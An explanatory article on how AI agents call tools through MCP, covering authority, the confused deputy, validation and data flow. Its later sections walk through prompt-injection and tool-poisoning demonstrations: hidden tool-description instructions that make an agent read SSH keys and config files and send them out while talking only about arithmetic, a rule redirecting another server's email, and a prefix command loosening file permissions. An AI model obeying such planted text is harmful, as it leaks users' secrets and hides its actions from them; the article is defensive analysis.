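# Tool calling in AI agents: what changes hands when a tool runs, and what authority it grants

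## Agents, tools and the meaning of authority

An AI agent uses tool calling to act on anything beyond its own text. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop and connects to tools, which are functions that search the web, read a file, query a database, send an email or move money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. A program called the host, which runs the model and holds the conversation, carries out the request or forwards it to another program. The host then adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model reads when producing its next output.

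When an AI agent opens a file or sends an email, the model requests the action and ordinary software carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into four steps: the model receives definitions of the available tools, it emits a structured call, the host executes the call, and the result may influence what the model writes next. A call that the host declines to run has no effect. What an agent can do therefore depends on the access that the software holds. For example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool along with login details, or a code-execution tool along with the tokens that Google's interface requires (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*).

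Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation broadly enough to cover any request through a model that makes an outside system read, compute, transmit or change something, so reading counts as acting. Even a search, which looks harmless next to a bank transfer, sends a query out and brings in text written by a stranger.

### The parties to a call

Suppose an employee tells an assistant at work to move Thursday's meeting and let the attendees know. At least six parties are involved. One is an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets hosts discover and call tools offered by separate programs.

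| Party | Part in the call | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| User (the employee) | Sets the task | That the deployer chose sound tools and that the host will ask before doing anything serious |
| Deployer (the employer) | Picks the model and tools, sets policy, supplies credentials | That the authors of those tools wrote what they claim to have written |
| Model | Reads the context and writes the call | That the text in the context comes from where it appears to come from |
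| Host (the assistant application) | Runs or forwards the call, applies policy, asks for consent | That the server does what its tool definition states |
| MCP server (the calendar connector) | Turns the call into work on files or a request to a service | That the call reflects what the user wants |
| Upstream service (the calendar provider) | Changes the calendar | That whoever presents a valid credential may use it this way |

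According to the Model Context Protocol's description of its architecture, the host has most of the responsibility for security. It controls which connections exist and enforces security policies and consent requirements. Servers can run locally or remotely. A diagram in an earlier version of the protocol's *Architecture* page shows one host connected to two servers on the user's machine, one for files and code repositories and one for a database, and to a third server across the internet that provides access to external services. The concern with a local server is what it can reach on the machine, while with a remote server it is what the host or the user sends it.

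Surapani and colleagues rank the parties by authority. The human user is the legitimate source of authority, the deployer can narrow it, and the planning model ranks below both. They call the planning model "not an inherently trusted decision-maker", so something else has to check the actions it proposes. Tool endpoints come last, and they are both resources the agent needs authority to use and sources of text that others can write. For example, an agent needs authority to read an email inbox, but anyone with the address can put text in it.

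This arrangement fits poorly with how ordinary software checks permission. In a conventional application, an authenticated user clicks a button and the service checks whether that user is allowed to take that action. With an agent, one party asks for the task, another chooses the action, a third holds the credential, and a fourth receives the request. The calendar provider in the example receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but neither necessarily shows whether the idea of moving the meeting came from the employee or from a sentence in an email.

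### How tool use spread

ReAct, a research method published in 2022, had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searches. Toolformer, a research system published in early 2023, trained a model to decide when to call external APIs. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its commercial API, so that a developer could describe a function and get back a structured request to run it. Other providers followed with their own versions, but developers still had to write the code connecting each application to each tool.

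Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to standardise that connection. It affected trust at least as much as convenience. Until then, developers had often written the functions they gave a model. With a common standard, anyone can publish a server that anyone else can plug into an agent. Stein notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support the protocol.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, counted public tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by searching GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, repositories with no stars, and entries that a language model classified as not being real servers. The remaining 19,388 servers described 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The same method gives about 4,888 tools for January 2025, so the public stock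 grew roughly 36-fold in thirteen months. Two-thirds of the tools are for software development and other IT work.

The mix of tools also changed. Stein sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools make up 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

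These download figures are an imperfect measure of tool use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download counts, and a download records an installation, whether or not an agent ever called the tool. The method also credits each installation equally to every tool on the server, and it misses remote servers that need no download. The 65% is therefore closer to a measure of what developers are trying out than of what agents do all day. The direction of the trend looks more reliable than its exact size. Human experts agreed with the automated sorting into perception, reasoning and action 81% of the time, a decent rate, and the rise was even steeper among tools from registered companies (21% to 71%).

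The study's download figures matter more to anyone worried about running a tool that nobody has examined. Servers officially published by established companies provide 8,469 of the tools, under 5% of the total, but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Most downloads therefore come from a publisher the user can at least name, but the other 33 million do not carry that assurance. Agents are also helping to write more of the code. The share of new servers showing signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This assistance lets tools appear faster than people can read them, though it does not in itself make a tool unsafe.

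### Permission and authority

Counting an agent's tools shows how many functions it could call, but not how much it can bring about by calling them. Computer security distinguishes the two with the terms "permission" and "authority". In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it.

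Alan Karp, a computer scientist, gave an example in *Permity*, a mailing-list discussion started by Nicol (2026). A web server stores the text of a home page in a file that only the administrator and the server program have permission to read. When a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file and sends back its contents, so the visitor has the authority to see everything in the file without having permission to read it. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that secrets in the file are safe.

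Karp draws a further consequence that fits agents closely. Authority depends on how the thing one calls behaves, so if its behaviour changes, the caller's authority changes too, with the permission exactly as before. A host's settings may record that an agent is allowed to call a calendar tool. That is a permission. What the agent can cause by calling it depends on the tool's code and on the tool's own access, and the tool's author can alter the code next week. (Usage is not uniform. Nicol objected that the two words are near-synonyms in everyday English, and other security writers use "authority" more narrowly.)

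The classic rule for granting access is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), held that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage when a program goes wrong, because it can misuse only the privileges it holds. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents, arguing that access should be decided at each tool call rather than granted through one broad credential at the start.

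Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. For example, an agent may be permitted to use only three tools, but if one of them runs arbitrary commands on the user's computer, the restriction barely limits the agent's authority.

### Ambient authority

Programs often have more access than they need, partly because of ambient authority. This is access that a program has because of where it runs or who it runs as, without its requests having to name that access. A 2016 summary of *Capability Myths Demolished* observes that files on Unix systems work this way. A program that a user starts need only give a file's name to open any file that the user can open.

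Miller and Shapiro show the drawback of this with two Unix commands that both copy one file to another. In the first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program `cp` receives two file names as text. It has to be able to open any file the user might have named, so it needs all of the user's access to the file system to copy one file. In the second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files beforehand and gives `cat` a direct connection to each. On current systems `cat` also runs with all of the user's access, but the copy would still work if `cat` had only those two connections.

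Tool calls mostly resemble the first command. The model writes a file path, an email address or an account number as text, and the tool must already have access to anything that text could name. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the underlying problem to separating the name of a resource from the right to use it. Systems that keep lists of who may access what always have this separation. The alternative is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it, like the open file that `cat` receives.

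### The confused deputy

The danger takes its name from a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The story took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and Hardy described it as nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for the company on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. One day a user who had come across that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission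 to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access there. A check for the billing file alone would leave every other sensitive file exposed, and someone would have to extend it whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the staff later granted the licence for a different purpose.

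Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence attached to it, and could not specify which one it was using for each task. This made it a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone not entitled to it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and programs also had authority over things other than files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, the user would pass in another for the debugging output, and a file name alone, such as BILL, would not open anything.

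### Why agents make easy deputies

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. In the indirect form, an attacker places the text where the agent will come across it, such as in a web page, a shared document or an incoming email. The attack works because the user's request, the deployer's rules, the tool definitions and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as text in one context. A sentence in a retrieved document can be phrased just like one from the user, and training only partly protects the model from acting on it. Attackers can also put such text in a tool's definition, which is called tool poisoning.

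*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants a summary of one email. The task requires only reading. If the agent also has tools for sending, forwarding and deleting mail, and an attacker has put instructions in the email to forward the inbox, the inbox is protected only if the model refuses. The attacker has no access to the account and needs only to influence how the agent uses the access it has on the user's behalf.

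This goes further than Hardy's case in two ways. Hardy's culprit was the person running the compiler, but someone who writes a malicious email doesn't have to use the agent at all. Injected text can also change which action the agent takes, whereas the compiler did what its code specified with a filename it should not have accepted. Tymshare's system call would also be hard to carry over, because it relied on the compiler's programmers to mark each file operation with the authority behind it. A model supplying that mark would have to judge on whose behalf it was making a call, using a mix of text that includes the attacker's.

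Iyer and Babu's conclusion that such agents are confused deputies "by construction" is slightly too strong, because the problem requires both a party whose text reaches the model and authority that the agent holds but that party lacks. An agent that reads only what its own user wrote has no outsider to confuse it. As Stein observes, an agent with no action tools can be misled into telling its user something false but cannot transfer the money itself. Agents that do useful work tend to meet both conditions, because people want them to read outside material and act on accounts. A related confusion can arise without any model, when a server that acts for many users mishandles the access they have granted it.

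Surapani and colleagues suggest drawing two maps of any agent system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of text came from and where it can flow. A tool call appears on both maps. The tool receives arguments, sometimes a credential, and, if it runs locally, some access to the machine. In return, the agent receives text, first the tool's definition and later its results, which helps determine the next call.

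## A tool call step by step

Suppose Ana, who runs a design studio, asks an assistant to send the March invoice to Northwind, a client. The host has connected the model to a tool called `send_file`.

### From definition to answer

The host first sends the model Ana's message along with the definitions of the available tools. A definition contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The schema uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. In MCP's format, the definition of `send_file` might look like this:

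```json
{
  "name": "send_file",
  "description": "Email a file from the studio's shared drive.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path":      { "type": "string" },
      "recipient": { "type": "string", "format": "email" }
    },
    "required": ["path", "recipient"]
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page also allows a display title, icons, a schema for the tool's output, and annotations that describe how the tool behaves. The tool's author writes all of these, which makes tool poisoning possible.

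The model then writes the call. In Anthropic's format, described in *Handle tool calls*, the response has a stop reason of `tool_use` and contains one or more blocks, each with an identifier, the tool's name and an input object holding the arguments. Here the input might contain the path `/invoices/march-northwind.pdf` and the recipient `accounts@northwind.example`. Ana typed neither. The model took them from elsewhere in its context, perhaps from a folder listing and an old email. In that case, whoever wrote the email influenced which address the model used.

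Nothing has happened yet outside the conversation. The host parses the block, matches the name to a tool it knows, checks the arguments against the schema and applies any policy of its own, such as asking Ana to confirm. It then sends the call to the tool, which fetches the file, passes it to a mail service and returns a result such as "Sent march-northwind.pdf to accounts@northwind.example".

The host adds that result to the conversation. Anthropic has developers put it in a `tool_result` block inside a new message with the "user" role, which also carries Ana's own words. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use*, a guide to running Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud, shows the block repeating the identifier of the call it answers. OpenAI has a separate "tool" role for results, and Google's Gemini has a "function" role, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026). These labels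 mark where a result begins and ends, but they don't show whether the text inside is true. If `send_file` also copied the invoice to the tool's author, the result could leave that out, and the model would have no other way to detect it.

Finally, in the flow OpenAI describes, the application sends the model the tool definition, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output, and receives a text response. The model may instead write another call, and the loop repeats. Tool output normally stays in the context for later steps until the host removes or summarises it.

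### What validation establishes

Models sometimes write malformed calls, with a field missing or a word where a number belongs. Schema-constrained output prevents many of these errors. A model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and the provider's software can rule out any next token that would break the schema. OpenAI offers this on supported models through a setting called `strict`, which makes the arguments of a function call follow the developer's schema. With `strict` on, OpenAI rejects requests whose schemas fall outside the subset of JSON Schema it supports.

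This guarantees the form of an argument but cannot establish whether Ana, or anyone acting for her, is entitled to the file, recipient or amount the argument names. The table adds a hypothetical payment tool to the invoice example and assumes a fairly tight schema.

| Argument | What the schema requires | A value that passes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| `path` | Text beginning with `/invoices/` | Another client's invoice in the same folder |
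| `recipient` | A well-formed email address | A stranger's address, copied from a malicious email |
| `amount` | A number between 0 and 5,000 | 4,900 for a bill that Ana paid yesterday |

A developer can tighten the schema further, for example by listing the only five addresses the tool accepts, which would exclude the stranger. But a schema applies the same rules to every caller, and whether a call should be allowed also depends on facts outside the argument, namely who asked, whose account the tool is using and what has already happened. Even the path rule can be evaded, because a path can start in the invoices folder and then leave it with "..", which means the parent directory. A program that knows the relevant facts has to make these decisions when the call arrives. The Model Context Protocol therefore makes validating inputs and implementing access controls separate duties for servers.

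An MCP tool may declare an output schema. The server must then return structured data that conforms to it, and the host should check that it does. In the protocol's weather example, `temperature` and `humidity` are numbers and `conditions` is text. A valid text field can contain a hidden instruction, which a number can't, so a developer who only needs numbers gains some protection by asking only for numbers. This protection depends on the host passing on only the structured data, because MCP recommends that servers also return the same data as plain text for older hosts.

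Errors also return text. If a call names an unknown tool or is malformed, the server returns a protocol error, which the model can rarely fix. If the tool rejects a date in the past or an outside service fails, the server returns a tool execution error, and the specification recommends showing it to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. Because the tool's author writes the error message, a tool can influence the model's next call by refusing the current one.

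The July 2026 version of MCP accepts a wider range of JSON Schema than the previous version, including conditions and alternatives that take a lot of computation to check. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* therefore recommends limiting a schema's depth or the time spent validating it, so that a malicious schema cannot tie up the host. It also forbids software from automatically fetching parts of a schema from a network address. Otherwise, a host could contact an address chosen by the tool's author just by reading a definition.

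### The same call over MCP

MCP adds another pair of messages to this loop. The host sends a `tools/list` request to each server and converts the definitions it receives into the format the model provider expects. When the model writes a call, the host converts it into a `tools/call` request and sends that to the right server, so the model and the server never communicate directly. MCP's documents use "client" for the part of the host that holds the connection.

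Under the version of 28 July 2026, the invoice request could travel to a remote server like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: send_file
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "send_file",
   "arguments": {
     "path": "/invoices/march-northwind.pdf",
     "recipient": "accounts@northwind.example"},
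   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "studio-assistant", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The request states the protocol version and what the host can do, so the server does not have to remember an earlier message. In the previous version, the host opened with an `initialize` request and received a session identifier that it attached to every later message. A comparison published by the Model Context Protocol (2026) before the release shows that this identifier tied the host to whichever copy of the server had issued it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped the opening exchange and the session in July, so any copy of a server can now handle any request.

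A deeper problem with sessions was that nobody had settled how long one lasted. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one for as long as they ran, and web applications typically opened one per page load. A shopping cart stored in the session could disappear before the next call or be shared across every conversation in the window.

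Two details of the new format affect security. Hosts and servers each report their own name and version, but these are unverified, and the specification advises against relying on them for security decisions. The HTTP headers also repeat the method and tool name from the body, so that a gateway in front of the server can authorise a request without reading the body. An attacker could therefore name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that servers must reject any request in which the header and body disagree.

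The older version has not disappeared. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support for the new version as still rolling out across Claude products. The specification also includes rules for hosts that connect to servers built for earlier versions.

### Lists that hosts cache and servers filter

A server must now attach two caching hints to its tool list. `ttlMs` sets how long, in milliseconds, a host may treat the list as fresh. The specification's example uses 300,000, or five minutes. `cacheScope` marks the list as public or private.

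Lists were hard to cache safely while they might differ from one session to the next. Alexander points to agents that start many helper agents, each of which had to fetch every server's list again. With five servers, 20 helpers would make 100 requests, or only five if they can share cached lists.

The freshness period is a hint, and a server may change its tools before the period runs out. A server can also notify hosts that have subscribed to changes, and they should then discard the cached copy at once. Neither mechanism covers changes to the tool's code, which its author can make without changing the definition.

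The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) page permits any shared cache to serve a tool list marked public to any user, even if the server originally sent it in reply to an authenticated request. If a server tailors its list to each user but marks it public by mistake, a cache could show one customer another customer's tools.

A server may tailor its tool list to the credential sent with the request. An access token is a credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits, and its scopes are the actions it permits. According to the official Model Context Protocol draft of the tools page, a server can limit the list to tools that the caller's scopes allow. If Ana's token permits reading files but not sending them, the server can leave `send_file` off the list. This keeps an unusable definition out of the context, but a program can still request a tool that wasn't listed,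 so the server must also check the token on every call.

The July version forbids a server's tool list from changing as a side effect of a call. Previously a database server could list only `connect_database` at first, then add `query` and `list_tables` once the model had called it. Now the server has to list all three from the start, and `query` takes a connection identifier as an argument. A reviewer can therefore see every tool available to a given credential before making any calls. The list can still change for other reasons, such as when the developer releases a new version of the server.

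### Handles in place of sessions

That connection identifier is an explicit state handle, which replaces the memory that sessions used to provide. In Alexander's main example, a shop's server offers a tool called `create_basket`, which returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model includes that identifier in each later call to `add_item` or `checkout`, and the server uses it to look up the basket. MCP has no special message for handles, so they are sent as ordinary text, first in a result and later in an argument.

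Alexander argues that handles let agents share one resource while keeping another separate, which sessions could not do. For example, several helper agents shopping for one order need to share a basket, but each needs its own browser. One shared session would mix up the browsers, while separate sessions would split the basket. With handles, the agent in charge creates one basket and passes its identifier to all the helpers, and each helper opens its own browser.

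The model now has to copy identifiers correctly, but Alexander says models already do this reliably with file paths and web addresses. Long conversations are harder, because the host may summarise them to save space and drop the identifier, leaving the model with no way to refer to the basket. Alexander replies that losing old tool results would also make the model forget what was in a session's basket. That is fair, although a server with a working session would still know which basket to use.

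A handle such as a basket identifier passes through the context, the chat history and perhaps the instructions to other agents, so other people may see it. A server that authenticates its users should treat the handle only as a name and check on every call that the user is allowed to use that basket. Without authentication, anyone who obtains the handle can use it, so it has to be hard to guess and should expire.

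### What a server can request mid-call

Suppose the shared drive holds two March invoices for Northwind. The server can reply to the call with a result of type `input_required`, containing a question for Ana and a small schema for her answer. The host shows her the question, then resends the original call with her answer attached and a new request number. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), this exchange replaces an earlier design in which the server sent its own request to the host while the first call was still open.

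The server may also include text called `requestState`, which the host must return unchanged without inspecting it. This text lets the server pick up where it left off without storing anything, but someone could alter it before it comes back. If it recorded that Ana had approved one invoice, an edit could make it look as though she had approved another. The specification therefore requires servers to treat the text as attacker-controlled and, where it affects access, to protect it cryptographically against changes. It also recommends binding the text to one user and one request, with a short expiry. Someone could still replay the same approval before it expires, so a server that must accept an approval only once has to keep its own record.

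In the release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said that its tools would be able to use such questions to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data. The questions protect a user whose model has misinterpreted the task or followed instructions in a malicious email, but they don't protect against a malicious server, because its author can leave the question out or word it misleadingly.

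Servers can use the same mechanism for two older features that the July version deprecated. One of them, sampling, lets a server request text from the host's model. The server supplies the messages and can propose its own tools and a system prompt (standing instructions for the model). It could also ask the host to include context from every connected server, though MCP has separately deprecated that option. In Ana's case, an invoice tool might have requested text generated using her calendar as context. The host may refuse or alter these requests, and the specification recommends that a person be able to review them.

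Roots tell a server which directories the host considers relevant, but they are only guidance. The Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots* guide notes that a server "still reaches the filesystem with its own permissions", and the official software doesn't enforce the list on either side. The protocol's proposal to deprecate both features describes roots as vague in meaning and used by few hosts or servers. Hosts that support either feature can keep doing so for at least twelve months after the July release, so a server may still request them.

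### Who runs the tool and who sees the data

A model's request has the same general form wherever the tool runs, but where the tool runs determines who handles the data. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* mainly distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. MCP servers add two more places where a tool can run. The table assumes that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI hosts the model, as it does for most commercial assistants.

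| Where the tool runs | Who sees the arguments | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's code | Model provider, the developer's application and any service it contacts | The application first, then the provider in whatever form the application passes on |
| Model provider | The provider, any outside service the tool contacts, and the application when the response arrives | The provider first, then the application |
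| Local MCP server | Model provider, host and the server program on the user's machine | The server program, then the host, then the provider |
| Remote MCP server | Model provider, host, the server's operator and any gateway that reads the request | The operator, then the host, then the provider |

The provider appears in every row because its model writes the arguments and ordinarily reads the results, even when the tool runs on the user's own laptop. If a local tool reads Ana's accounts and returns them in full, they go to the provider unless the model runs on her own machine or the host strips the result first.

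Developers have the most control when their own code runs the tool. The call arrives as a request, which they can inspect, change or refuse before anything happens. When a search runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, the results come back in the same response as the model's answer, so the developer's code doesn't see the query until after the search has run. The developer can still choose whether to offer the search tool.

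Local and remote MCP servers differ mainly in who else receives the data. A local server's developer need not receive any of it, but the program can send it to them unless something on the machine prevents it. A remote server's operator receives the arguments in every call. Other companies' equipment may also receive some of them, because a tool definition can direct the host to copy chosen arguments into HTTP headers for routing. The MCP specification warns developers not to copy passwords or personal information this way.

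A remote server may belong to an outside provider or to the company that uses it. For example, MCP tunnels, which Anthropic offers as a research preview, connect Claude to servers inside a company's private network without exposing them to the public internet. The company runs these servers itself, but the results still reach Anthropic when its model reads them.

### Parallel calls, tools on demand and calls from code

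A model can write several calls in one response. Claude, OpenAI's models and Gemini all support these parallel calls, and OpenAI lets developers turn them off. In MCP's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris and London, and the model requests both before it reads either result. The identifiers match each result to its call. The model has already written the London request when it reads the Paris result, so text in that result cannot alter the request. The model also cannot use the first result to notice that the second call was a mistake, so a call that depends on another's result belongs in a later round.

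Every definition takes up room in the context, whether or not the model uses the tool. In an example from AWS's guide, a request to a 2024 Claude model included a tool that looks up a radio station's most popular song. The request used 375 input tokens, which covered the definition, the question and any instructions that the provider added. The model's reply used 36. If the application sends everything back with the result, the next request contains roughly 411 tokens plus those in the result. One tool adds little, but an assistant connected to hundreds has all their definitions in its context on every round. Caching MCP lists reduces requests to the server but doesn't free any room in the context.

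Hosts can reduce the load by adding tool definitions to the context only when they are needed. In OpenAI's documented scheme, a developer marks a tool with `defer_loading`, and the model searches for it when a task seems to need it. The matching definition then enters the context, and the model can call the tool. Keeping the descriptions of unused tools out of the context improves security as well as saving space. But if the search relies on descriptions, a tool's author has a reason to write one that matches as many tasks as possible. A host that wants to review definitions also has to do so before making them searchable, since the model may load one halfway through a task.

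Calling tools from code changes the loop more. The model writes a short program that calls the tools, processes their results and returns only what the model needs. OpenAI calls this Programmatic Tool Calling. The developer chooses which tools the program may use. Suppose Ana asks how much her clients owe in total, and the answer requires reading 200 invoices. With ordinary calls, the text of all 200 enters the model's context. A program can instead read the invoices, add up the unpaid amounts and return only the total.

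A malicious sentence in one of those invoices never reaches the model if the program returns only the total, but it does if the program returns the notes field of each unpaid invoice. The program also passes data from one tool to the next without the model reading it, so a mistake in its logic can repeat across 200 calls before the model sees any output. OpenAI lets a program use deferred tools only if the model loaded them before starting it, because a running program cannot search for more. The set of tools is therefore fixed before the program starts, but their arguments may still come from data the model has never read.

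## How text from a tool can change what the agent does

A tool gives the model text in its definition before any call and in whatever it returns after each call. Either can change what the agent does next. The table lists these channels, using Ana's `send_file` tool as the example where it fits.

| Channel | When the model reads it | Who writes it | What an attacker could put there |
|---|---|---|---|
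| Tool name | When the host loads the definition | The tool's author | A name close to that of a trusted tool |
| Description | When the host loads the definition | The tool's author | A false rule about this tool or another one |
| Parameter schema | When the host loads the definition | The tool's author | An extra argument that asks for unrelated data |
| Result | After a call | The author, and anyone whose text the tool retrieves | A sentence in an email that addresses the assistant |
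| Error message | After a failed call | The author, or an outside service that failed | A "correction" that asks for a different file |
| Linked resource | When the agent opens the link | Whoever controls the file or page | A document with instructions buried in it |

Results can be pictures as well as text. Anthropic tests its browser agents with attacks that the model sees in screenshots.

Results, errors and linked files may contain text written by people the tool's author doesn't know, so even an honest author cannot vouch for that text.

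### Instructions and data in the same text

Databases have a similar weakness. If a program pastes a customer's name into a database command, a customer can type a name that contains another command. The standard fix is to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no such separate input, so even the labels that a host puts around a tool's output are more text for the model to interpret.

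Tools depend on the model following some of the instructions in their text, so a developer can't simply train it to ignore them all. A tool's description may specify a date format, and an error message may include an instruction to shorten a query. If Ana asks the assistant to install a program using its setup guide, she wants it to carry out the guide's instructions. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's task, and an attacker can write one that appears to serve it.

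Microsoft (2026) argues that changing a tool's description can redirect an agent as effectively as changing its system prompt. The best current models resist most of the attacks in published tests, so the programmer Simon Willison's claim that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens" is too strong for them.

### Tool poisoning

The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers built a tool that adds two numbers and also takes a text argument called `sidenote`. In the tool's description, they hid instructions for the model to read two files on the user's machine and pass their contents in that argument. One was the host's configuration file, which often holds credentials for other MCP servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which lets its holder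 log in to other computers. The researchers also included hidden instructions to talk about arithmetic and not mention the files.

The researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a widely used coding agent, which read the files and sent them to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view hid the full argument. The user would have seen what looked like a request to add two numbers.

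The function's code only returned the sum. The agent used its own access to the machine to read the files, then passed the stolen data to the function as an ordinary argument. A reviewer who checked the function for code that opens files would have found none.

Invariant Labs blames the way many hosts showed users a simplified version of each tool but gave the model the full description. The company recommends that hosts display the full text and mark which parts the model will see. Users could then review the descriptions, though few will read those of a hundred tools. A tool's author can also change its description after the user has approved it.

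Microsoft describes how the same attack could work in a finance department. An agent there has access to a list of approved vendors, email and an outside service that checks bank details. The service's description contains a hidden instruction to send a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices with each query, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the summary to the service. The analyst is allowed to read those invoices and the company has approved the service, so no single step looks wrong. The case is an illustration, but Microsoft says the underlying techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents. It does not identify the affected organisations.

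### Influence before the first call

A malicious tool can affect an agent without running, because the host usually loads the tool's description when it connects to the server. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* calls attacks at this stage "line jumping" because they reach the model before the host asks the user to approve anything.

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a tool description in which it falsely stated that the user's computer ran an unusual operating system where every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was itself a command that let every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home directory. The hosts and models the company tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools.

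This weakens the usual safeguard of asking the user before each call. The request on screen comes from the trusted command tool and doesn't name the malicious server. A careful user could still notice the prefix and refuse. Trail of Bits doubts that many would, since people tend to consult assistants about things they don't know well, and several coding tools let users turn approval off. A description could also cause harm without any call, for example by leading the model to write code with a subtle security flaw that the user then copies into a product.

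Invariant Labs showed that one server can change how an agent uses another server's tool. It connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a claim that, because of a technical problem, the email tool had to send every message to one particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email somebody else, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address. The change appeared only in the call's arguments.

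MCP is supposed to keep servers apart, and the two servers in this experiment never exchanged a message. But the model had both servers' descriptions in its context, and it applied the malicious server's false rule to the other server's email tool. In Karp's terms, the malicious server had no permission to use the email tool but gained some authority over it. The attacker can do more damage when the agent also has private data and a way to send it out.

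These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but they include no success rates. Disconnecting unused servers is an easy precaution that reduces the number of outside parties whose text the model reads. Loading tool definitions only when a task needs them has a similar effect, but neither precaution helps if the tool the user wants is the poisoned one.

### Honest tools that return hostile text

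An email reader can work as its author promised and still pass the agent an attack written by a stranger. Checking the author's reputation or the tool's code doesn't protect the agent from malicious text in the next email. The same is true of tools that read web pages, support tickets or public code repositories.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attacker by what they control. A supply-chain attacker tampers with packages, plug-ins or tool definitions, and defences include signed software, dependency scanning and sandboxes. An attacker who controls outside content writes the pages and emails that a tool later retrieves. Defences against this attacker include labels showing where text came from, lists of allowed sources and least privilege.

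| Precaution | Against a malicious tool | Against hostile text from an honest tool |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full definition before enabling the tool | Can reveal a poisoned description | No help |
| Compare the definition with a stored fingerprint | Reveals later changes to the definition | No help |
| Check who published the tool | Makes the author accountable, without proving the tool safe | No help |
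| Restrict which sources the tool may read | Little help, since the author can write the result | Excludes many outside authors |
| Return only the numbers or fixed categories a task needs | Blocks written instructions in the result, but the values may be false | Blocks written instructions in the result |
| Scan results for injected instructions | Catches some attacks | Catches some attacks |
| Remove tools the task doesn't need | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

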